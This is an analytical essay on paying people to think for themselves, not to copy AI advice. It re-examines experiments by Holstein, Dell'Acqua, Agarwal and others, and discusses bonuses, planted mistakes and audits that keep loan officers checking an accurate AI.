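A bonus for correct decisions pays a loan officer the same whether she studies the file or copies the computer's recommendation. Copying takes much less work, so she may copy even when she would judge the loan better herself. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying people extra for right answers they reach on their own.

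### When accepting advice is worth it

Their proposal builds on a model by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*. A person sees an AI's advice and either accepts it or solves the case herself. A right decision earns her a reward γ and a wrong one costs her a penalty β. Solving the case also costs her effort, worth λ. If the AI is right with probability P_AI, accepting its advice brings her an average of

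γP_AI − β(1 − P_AI).

If she is right with probability P_H when she works alone, solving brings her

γP_H − β(1 − P_H) − λ.

Accepting is at least as good as solving when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

The last term is the amount of accuracy she will give up to avoid the work. Suppose that γ is 4, β is 2, λ is 1.2 and she is right 75% of the time. She then accepts the advice of any AI that is right at least

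0.75 − 1.2/6 = 55%

of the time. At exactly 55%, accepting and solving both bring her 1.3 units. She may understand perfectly well that she is the better judge, but the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort to her.

Higher stakes reduce this gap slowly. To shrink it from 20 percentage points to 2, the bank would have to make the reward and penalty ten times as large.

Whether this is a problem depends on whose interests count. Bansal and colleagues treat the person's effort as a loss to the team of person and AI, so accepting the less accurate AI can be the team's best choice. Holstein and colleagues call the same gap a misalignment of incentives, which fits if the bank has more at stake than the officer. Suppose a wrong decision costs the bank 60 units more than a right one, and costs the officer 6 units more. An extra 20 percentage points of accuracy is then worth 12 units to the bank but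 only 1.2 to her. If the bank also has only 6 units at stake, it gains nothing by paying her to do the work.

Bansal and colleagues changed the AI instead of the pay. People tend to solve cases themselves when the AI is unsure, so the researchers trained models to do better on the cases where people would accept the advice, even if overall accuracy fell. This usually raised the expected benefit, which they calculated from the models' stated confidence, but the benefit calculated from actual right and wrong decisions usually fell.

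### Paying for the effort

Holstein and colleagues add a bonus θ for each case that a person solves correctly on her own. Solving now brings her

(γ + θ)P_H − β(1 − P_H) − λ,

and she accepts the advice when

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θP_H − λ)/(γ + β).

The last term disappears when θP_H = λ, so the right bonus is

θ = λ/P_H = 1.2/0.75 = 1.6.

She earns it on 75% of the cases she solves, an average of 1.2 units per case, which exactly covers her effort. She then accepts advice only from an AI that is right at least 75% of the time, as the bank would want.

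A larger bonus would make her rely on the AI too little. If the bank doubled it to 3.2 units, the threshold would rise to 95%, and she would solve cases herself even when the AI was right 90% of the time and she was right only 75%.

### Sorting distorted photographs

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea with 180 online participants in the United States, in three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, from "very low" to "very high". They could accept that answer or pick a category themselves on a second screen, which no longer showed the AI's answer.

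The researchers chose ten photographs on which people usually did better than the AI, ten on which the AI usually did better, and ten on which the two did about equally well. Every group could earn up to £1.80 in performance pay, but what people earned it for varied by group.

| Payment for a right answer | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the AI's answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
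| Solving, AI confidence below 50% | 6p | 6p | 9p |
| Solving, AI confidence 50% or higher | 6p | 6p | 3p |

The bonus groups therefore earned half as much as the comparison group for accepting a right answer. This lower payment may have caused part of any change in behaviour.

| Result | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
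| Correct, people usually better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Correct, AI usually better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Correct, about equal | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

In the targeted group, people accepted 10.1% of the advice when they could earn a bonus for solving the task themselves and 45.2% when they couldn't.

There was less over-reliance to correct than the 50.5% suggests. On photographs where people usually did better than the AI, the group without a bonus accepted only 22.1% of the AI's answers. The fixed bonus lowered this to 15.4% and the targeted bonus to 13.1%. On photographs where the AI usually did better, acceptance fell much further, from 73.4% to 29.7% with the fixed bonus and 52.3% with the targeted one. Both bonuses therefore mostly discouraged people from accepting good advice, although people's answers to these photographs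 became more accurate.

### Copying the AI to earn the bonus

The likely explanation is that many people still used the AI's answer after choosing to solve the case. They had already seen it, and a correct answer earned the bonus even if it matched the AI's.

The figures for the photographs on which the AI usually did better support the same conclusion. The AI had labelled these correctly, so everyone who accepted its answer was right. Without a bonus, people accepted 73.4% of the answers and were right 81.4% of the time. Of every 100 photographs, they therefore labelled about 27 themselves and got about 8 of those right, or 30%. By the same calculation, people with the fixed bonus were right on about 77% of those they labelled themselves. A bonus of 3 pence is unlikely to have made people that much better at labelling photographs most earlier viewers had got wrong. The calculation is rough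 because Holstein and colleagues weighted the two sets of averages differently.

They also counted how often people chose to solve a case and then gave the AI's answer. The rate was 17.3% without a bonus, 45.4% with the fixed bonus and 31.8% with the targeted one. Their preprint, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), reports lower rates of 17.1%, 38.2% and 27.2% with almost identical test statistics, so the exact rates are uncertain.

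Participants reached some of these matching answers on their own. If the AI is right about half the photographs and someone working alone gets 60% of those right, she will match it on 30% of all photographs without copying. One participant said they solved cases for the bonus when they were fairly sure of the answer and the AI agreed, so they may have thought about the photograph first. Another admitted that they tended to solve cases for the bonus even if the AI was right.

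The model shows why copying is so tempting. Suppose that choosing to solve a case and entering the AI's answer takes only 0.1 units of effort. With the supposedly correct bonus of 1.6, and an AI that is right 75% of the time, accepting its advice and solving the case honestly each bring the officer 2.5 units. Copying brings her

0.75 × 5.6 − 0.25 × 2 − 0.1 = 3.6.

She does better by copying the AI than by solving honestly whenever the AI is right more than about 60.5% of the time. The bonus was supposed to raise her threshold from 55% to 75%, but copying undoes most of that improvement, and the bank now pays her extra for copying.

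A targeted bonus is harder to exploit because it applies only when the AI is unsure. If the AI is right 40% of the time, copying brings her about 0.9 units, while solving honestly still brings her 2.5.

The fixed bonus was also too generous. Holstein and colleagues set it so that solving every photograph would earn as much as accepting every AI answer, assuming that solving one took 20 seconds. But people with the fixed bonus accepted few of the AI's answers and still completed almost 27 photographs in five minutes, so they spent at most about 11 seconds on each. At that speed, and with the 50% accuracy the researchers assumed, solving everything would earn about 81 pence, compared with 45 pence for accepting everything.

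An employer could prevent the simplest form of copying by hiding the AI's answer until people had given their own, but they could still consult another AI. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect such copying when nobody knows the right answers. The method measures how much workers' answers agree beyond what the AI's answers explain. Suppose an AI calls 50 loans safe. If two officers reject the same few of them more often than chance would predict, they have probably noticed something in the files. Officers who copy the AI also agree with each other, but its answers fully explain their agreement. The method needs several people to judge the same cases, which would be expensive for a bank.

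### Did accuracy improve?

Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus significantly raised overall accuracy from 64.3% to 65.3% (t = 5.04, p < 0.001). They give the size of the difference as 0.09 standard deviations, or 0.087 before rounding. In an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people, a difference of that size gives

t = 0.087 × √(60/2) ≈ 0.5.

Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 63 times in 100. Each group would need about 6,700 people for a difference this small to give a t of 5.04.

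The appendix to the study suggests where the extra people came from. Some participants completed more photographs than others, so the researchers gave each person a weight of

n / (p(1 − p)),

where n is the number of photographs completed and p is the share the person got right. Someone who completed 25 and got 64% right has a weight of 25 / (0.64 × 0.36) ≈ 109. Sixty such people have a total weight of about 6,500, which is close to the 6,700 people that the reported result would require.

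The test therefore probably treated the total weight as the number of participants. Some software does this by default. For example, the weighted t-test in the Python statistics package statsmodels assumes that the weights add up to the sample size, according to its documentation. Users with other kinds of weights need to rescale them first, as a reply in the mailing-list thread *Standard error of the mean for weighted data* shows. Holstein and colleagues don't name their software, so this explanation is an inference.

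An unweighted check leads to the same conclusion. The targeted group made about 1,400 judgments, so an improvement of 1 percentage point means about 14 more correct answers. Even if each judgment had come from a different person, the t-statistic would be only about 0.6.

If the reported effect sizes are correct, the targeted bonus could have changed overall accuracy by between a loss of about 3 points and a gain of about 5. The evidence that the fixed bonus reduced accuracy is equally weak. The most promising result is the rise from 49.9% to 57.3% on photographs where people usually did better than the AI, but an ordinary test gives only t ≈ 1.4 (p ≈ 0.17). A new experiment would need about 250 people per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size, and about 2,000 per group to detect the overall difference.

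The evidence for the drop in accepted advice is much stronger. Compared with the group without a bonus, acceptance was 1.59 standard deviations lower with the fixed bonus and 1.34 lower with the targeted one, which give ordinary t values of about 8.7 and 7.3.

However, the weighting probably exaggerates the size of this drop. For accepted advice, p is the share of answers a person accepted, and the formula gives the most weight to people who accepted almost nothing or almost everything. Suppose one person accepts 15 of 30 answers and another accepts 1. Their simple average is 27%, but with weights of 120 and 931, their weighted average is only 9%. Holstein and colleagues limited the most extreme weights, which reduces but doesn't remove the distortion. Averaging their figures for the three kinds of photograph gives acceptance rates of about 48% without a bonus, 21% with the fixed bonus and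 33% with the targeted one. Both drops are still large, but the experiment provides much better evidence that people chose to solve more cases themselves than that their judgment improved.

### What a bank would need

To target the bonus, a bank needs an AI whose confidence closely matches its accuracy. Holstein and colleagues adjusted their AI's confidence using photographs with known labels. If a bank's AI is very confident about some of its mistakes, the officer gets no bonus for the files where the bank most needs her to disagree.

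The bank could not use the experiment's cutoff of 50% either. An AI that chooses among 16 categories can be less than 50% confident in its best guess, but one that only approves or refuses loans can't be, because it would then choose the other answer. The bank would need a cutoff close to the officer's own accuracy, such as 75%.

Whoever pays the bonus must also know which decisions were right. Holstein and colleagues consider medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation promising because organisations record individual decisions and can later observe many of the results. They expect more difficulty where results take a long time to appear, as with loans.

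Effort and skill are harder to measure. If the officer who is right 75% of the time receives a bonus of 1.6 on every file, she will accept advice that is only 45% accurate on a difficult file that takes 3 units of effort. On an easy file that takes 0.3 units, she will reject advice unless it is at least 90% accurate. A single bonus therefore encourages her to work on easy files and leave the hard ones to the computer.

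A bank could estimate how much extra pay would make up for the effort of solving a case. It would offer officers a choice between accepting advice for one payment and solving the case themselves for a larger one, then change the amounts until they had no preference. Vasconcelos and colleagues used a similar method in their last maze experiment. But officers who knew their choices would determine the bonus would have a reason to exaggerate how much they disliked the work.

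The bank should also count how much work people finish. People offered the targeted bonus found the task more mentally demanding than people offered no bonus did. They also completed slightly fewer photographs, although the difference in number completed could be due to chance. Multiplying the number completed by accuracy gives about 15.4 right answers per person with the targeted bonus, compared with 16.3 without one. If the bank has a long queue of loan applications, it could pay for more careful thought and get fewer correct decisions each day.

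## What keeps people checking when the AI is almost always right?

A loan officer has less reason to check an AI's recommendations as the AI improves, because each check takes as long as before but is less likely to find a mistake. A bonus for catching mistakes and the fear of having to explain a missed one both become weaker motives to check.

### How much a caught mistake has to be worth

Suppose a check costs the officer c, the AI is wrong about a share ε of the files, and a check finds a mistake with probability d if there is one. If catching a mistake is worth V to her, checking pays only if

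εdV > c, that is, V > c/(εd).

Suppose a check costs $1, or about three minutes of her time, and finds 80% of mistakes. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, she has to check 25 files on average to catch one mistake, so V must exceed $25. If the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, she has to check 250 files and V must exceed $250.

V can be a bonus or the blame she avoids by catching a mistake. Blame has an extra weakness, because her supervisor may never notice what she missed. If he notices one missed mistake in four, being blamed has to be as bad for her as losing $1,000.

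The threshold also rises when mistakes are hard to find. In Beck and colleagues' experiment on emissions figures, workers caught only 31% of the mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. If workers catch mistakes at that rate and the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, V must exceed about $645.

The bank can do the same calculation with its own losses. If a missed mistake costs it $100, it shouldn't want anyone to spend $1 checking each file from an AI that is wrong 0.5% of the time. If a missed mistake costs it $10,000, each check is well worth the $1, but the officer still needs a reason to make it.

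False alarms matter more as the AI improves. Among 1,000 files, an AI with a 0.5% error rate makes about five errors, and the officer catches four of them if she checks every file. If she wrongly rejects 1% of the 995 correct recommendations, she adds about ten new mistakes. If the AI's error rate were 5%, she would catch 40 errors and still add about ten. A bank with a very accurate AI may therefore want a second person to review her rejections before it acts on them.

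### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people work less when their AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour, at their usual rates of about $40 on average, to review 44 applications for a software job and pick out the applicants who were good enough at maths. He knew the right answers because he had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's maths skills. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

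He randomly gave them either no AI or an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. They judged 12 practice applications with feedback, then 32 without feedback. The table shows the results for those 32, calculated from Dell'Acqua's estimates.

| AI assistance | Seconds per application | Advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
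| None | 20.2 | – | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate | 30.2 | 53% | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 18.8 | 74% | 74.4% |
| Over 99% accurate | 18.8 | 85% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, although everyone could earn the same bonus. This fits the idea that people put in less effort when their aid is better, but recruiters with the 85% AI were not significantly quicker than those with no AI. The less accurate AI slowed people down, perhaps because they weighed its doubtful advice against their own view. They did not click on significantly more information, so they may have spent the extra time thinking.

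The extra effort shrank within the hour. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent 12.5 seconds longer per application than the group without AI on the first 16 applications, and 7.8 seconds longer on the last 16. Their advantage in accuracy hardly changed, so they may have become more efficient.

Dell'Acqua concludes that a worse AI can lead to better decisions. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on time. The difference between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a second measure, which accounted for recruiters' confidence, the 75% AI's advantage was borderline (p ≈ 0.05).

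Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the AI with 85% accuracy would have been right about 11 percentage points more often on its own than the recruiters who used it. The recruiters rejected about 26 of every 100 recommendations, and about 18 of those 26 must have been right for the recruiters' accuracy to fall so far below the AI's. They were not accepting the AI's advice automatically, and they would have been more accurate if they had rejected less of it.

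Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the percentage. One AI was described as performing "very well" and making "a few mistakes", the other as performing "well" and making "some mistakes". The wording may have affected how hard people worked. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time and effort.

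### Who has the final say

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) analyses whether people work harder when they make the final decision themselves. In a simple version of the model, an officer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. She finds her favourite option, worth 1 to her, with probability e, and her effort lowers her payoff by e²/2. The AI finds the bank's favourite option, worth β to the officer, with probability E.

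If the AI has the final say, her work matters only when the AI finds nothing. She gains (1 − E)e from her effort, and after subtracting its cost, her best choice is

e = 1 − E.

If she has the final say, she can always use what she finds, and she falls back on the AI when she finds nothing. Her best choice is then

e = 1 − βE.

Suppose the AI succeeds 90% of the time and the bank's favourite option is worth half as much to her as her own favourite. Her effort is 0.1 if the AI decides and 0.55 if she decides. In both cases, she works less as the AI improves.

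In this model, the officer's extra effort comes entirely from her disagreement with the bank. If she wants exactly what the bank wants, β is 1 and her effort is 0.1 whether or not she has the final say. The model leaves out motives such as pride in making the decision herself.

Athey and colleagues show that an organisation may even prefer a less reliable AI. If the officer and the bank want the same thing and the AI has the final say, the bank gets the best decision with probability

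E + (1 − E)².

The officer makes the best decision 100% of the time with no AI, 75% of the time with an AI that succeeds half the time, and 91% of the time with one that succeeds 90% of the time. The result is this extreme because this version of the model assumes that an officer without an AI works hard enough to find the best decision every time. If she is right only 75% of the time at her best, the bank has much less to lose when she puts in less effort.

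### Leaving the confident cases to the AI

Organisations should worry more about lost effort if people respond strongly to a better AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measured this response with a fact-checking task. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true. People earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their own probability estimates. They could look things up, and they saw the right answer after each statement.

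Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the chance at 50%, even though they were paid for accuracy. This makes sense because they had less to gain from checking a confident answer.

In the second stage, with about 2,000 new participants, each person judged some statements with the AI's probability and some without it. Seeing the probability reduced the average time from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds and the share of statements for which people consulted outside sources from 69% to 63%. This drop in effort did little harm to the quality of what people worked out for themselves. Agarwal and colleagues found no reason to withhold the AI's probability or make it vaguer to keep people putting in effort.

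People's larger problem was trusting themselves too much. When the AI gave a statement less than a 33% or more than a 69% chance of being true, they would have been right more often by following it. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. But when the AI put the chance at 50%, they got 62% right, so their judgment was useful when the AI's estimate favored neither answer.

The best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and send people only the uncertain ones, along with the AI's probability. This got 74.9% of statements right, compared with 73.3% when people decided every case with the AI's help. It also cut the time people spent per statement, averaged over all statements, from 44.6 to about 20 seconds.

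In a 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement would still send people a substantial share of the statements but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The estimate is based on how earlier participants responded to GPT-4o's probabilities, so it assumes that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities in the same way.

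Sorting files by the AI's confidence can make checking worthwhile even when the AI is very accurate overall. Suppose a bank's AI is wrong about 5 of every 1,000 files, and 4 of those 5 are among the 100 files on which it is least confident. The error rate for those 100 is 4%, so V needs to exceed only about $31, compared with $1,125 for the other 900. The bank could reasonably stop asking the officer to check those 900, but it would then need another way to find out if the AI started making more mistakes on files it was confident about.

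### When rejecting advice takes extra work

People may also let a suspected mistake pass because reporting it is a nuisance. Beck and colleagues tested this by requiring half of their 2,784 participants to type in the correct emissions figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the other half only had to mark it as wrong.

People who had to type in a figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures. They accepted more of the wrong ones but also rejected fewer of the correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher in a simple comparison (68% against 66%), but no different once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

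This pattern makes sense if people need to be surer before they take on extra work. Suppose reporting a real mistake is worth $25 to an officer and writing it up costs her $5 of effort. She will report a file only if she thinks the AI is more than 20% likely to be wrong about it. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave the same way if they had to document each rejection of an AI's recommendation. If so, a bank that requires reasons only for overrides discourages officers from overriding the AI, even if it never blames anyone for a wrong override. The researchers suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct the rejected ones.

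They also varied whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong, but this made no difference to how well participants judged the next seven. Nobody appears to have told participants when the first three were wrong, so anyone who missed those mistakes had no reason to become more watchful.

### Planting mistakes

A bank can plant mistakes so that its officer has more to find. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener then gets a message that the threat was artificial if she reported it, or that she missed one if she didn't. The airport can use the results to see who needs training.

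In laboratory studies of visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is a reason to expect that showing screeners artificial weapons helps them catch real ones. This is harder to confirm at a checkpoint, because the airport knows how many artificial weapons its screeners catch but not how many real ones they miss. A better test would be to send people through with disguised weapons and compare screeners who often see artificial threats with screeners who seldom do.

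For the loan officer, the effect on the threshold is large. If the AI is wrong about 0.5% of files and the bank plants mistakes in another 5%, she can find a mistake in about 5.5% of them. Checking then pays if

V > 1 / (0.055 × 0.8) ≈ $23,

instead of $250. This works only if the bank rewards her for the planted mistakes as well as the real ones, and if she can't tell them apart.

Planting mistakes does not make checking cheaper for the bank. Over 1,000 files, a bonus of $250 for each of 4 real mistakes costs $1,000, and a bonus of $23 for each of 44 real or planted mistakes costs about the same. Both just cover the cost of 1,000 checks. Planting mistakes also does not make it worthwhile to check an AI whose real mistakes cost the bank very little.

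Planted mistakes give the officer a regular return on her work. If there are only real mistakes to find, she can check 250 files properly and still have about a 37% chance of catching none. With planted mistakes, she would almost certainly catch several. The bank also knows at once whether she has caught a planted mistake, whereas it may wait years to learn whether a loan was bad. It could base the whole bonus on planted mistakes, at a little over $25 for each one she catches.

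However, if the 50 planted mistakes in every 1,000 files are in made-up applications, the officer spends two and a half hours on applications that no customer submitted. If they are in real applications, the bank has to make sure it never refuses a customer because of a planted mistake.

Officers may also resent the practice if they feel that the bank is trying to trick them. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people respond best to accountability they consider legitimate. Telling staff in advance that some mistakes will be planted, and using missed ones more for training than for punishment, would probably reduce the resentment.

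The officer may learn to recognise planted mistakes without checking, perhaps because the made-up payslips all use the same layout. If she can spot half of them this way, only the other half give her a reason to check, and the threshold rises to about $42. If she can spot them all, it returns to $250. Her record would still look excellent, so the bank would wrongly believe she was checking carefully. Planted mistakes that are too easy can also mislead the bank, because someone who catches every swapped digit may still miss most mistakes that require knowledge of the rules to spot.

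Planted mistakes could also make her too suspicious. The AI would seem to be wrong 11 times as often as it is, so she may start to reject good recommendations. If planting raised her false alarms from 0.2% to 1% of correct recommendations, she would wrongly reject seven or eight more customers in every 1,000 files, more than the four or so real mistakes she could hope to catch.

### Auditing the decision or the check

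A bank can also audit a random sample of files. The effect on the officer depends heavily on whether the auditor looks for mistakes she missed or for checks she skipped.

Suppose the bank audits 5% of files and penalises her for each missed mistake it finds. Skipping a check adds a penalty only if the AI was wrong, she would have noticed, and the auditor picks that file. To make checking worthwhile, the penalty therefore has to exceed c/(0.05εd), which is $500 if the AI is wrong 5% of the time and $5,000 if it is wrong 0.5% of the time.

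Now suppose the auditor asks how she reached her decision and can tell whether she checked the file. She is penalized for skipping a check whenever the auditor picks that file, even if the AI was right. The penalty has to exceed only $1 / 0.05 = $20, however good the AI becomes.

| What the bank rewards or penalises | Amount needed if AI is wrong 5% of the time | Amount needed if AI is wrong 0.5% of the time |
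|---|---|---|
| Catching a real mistake | $25 | $250 |
| Catching a real or planted mistake (planted in 5% of files) | $12.50 | $23 |
| Missing a mistake, if an audit of 5% of files finds it | $500 | $5,000 |
| Skipping a check, if an audit of 5% of files finds it | $20 | $20 |

Reviewing the check itself is therefore the only one of these methods that doesn't weaken as the AI improves. But it is a form of process accountability, so people can satisfy it without thinking. An officer who knows what the auditor looks for can open every document and write a plausible note. If the auditor recognises only half of the skipped checks, the penalty has to double to $40.

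The auditor could make this harder by asking her about something she would know only if she had compared the documents, such as why the income on the payslip differs from the deposits in the account. He would have to ask soon after the decision, because she could eventually forget even a file she had read properly.

Audits also cost money. If an auditor takes half an hour to re-examine a file, at a cost of about $10, auditing 5% of 1,000 files costs $500 on top of the officer's wages for checking. If the bank instead pays her a bonus for catching mistakes, someone still has to establish which of her rejections were right. The bank also learns nothing about the mistakes she missed unless it audits files or waits for the loans to fail. A random audit lets the bank estimate how often the AI is wrong, which it needs to know to decide whether checking is still worthwhile.

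The methods are likely to become less effective for different reasons. A bonus per caught mistake has to grow each time the AI improves, and if the bank withdraws it, effort may fall for a while. The bank has to keep inventing new planted mistakes as officers learn to recognise the old ones. Random reviews of reasoning need neither growing bonuses nor new planted mistakes, but they may become routine for both the officer and the auditor. In the ten-month forecasting tournament, people held accountable for their process were less accurate than those held accountable for their results, so requiring good reasoning does not guarantee good decisions.

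An hour with an AI is too short to reveal most of these changes. Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked for about an hour, and half of the participants in the first stage of the fact-checking experiment finished within 44 minutes. Beck and colleagues warn that their task, with only ten tables, may have been too short for fatigue to appear. A bank could learn more by randomly assigning its officers to a bonus, planted mistakes or reviews of their reasoning for six months. Auditors who don't know the assignments would re-examine the same share of files from each group. The study would need many files, because an AI that is wrong 0.5% of the time gives each officer only about five real mistakes to find per thousand files.
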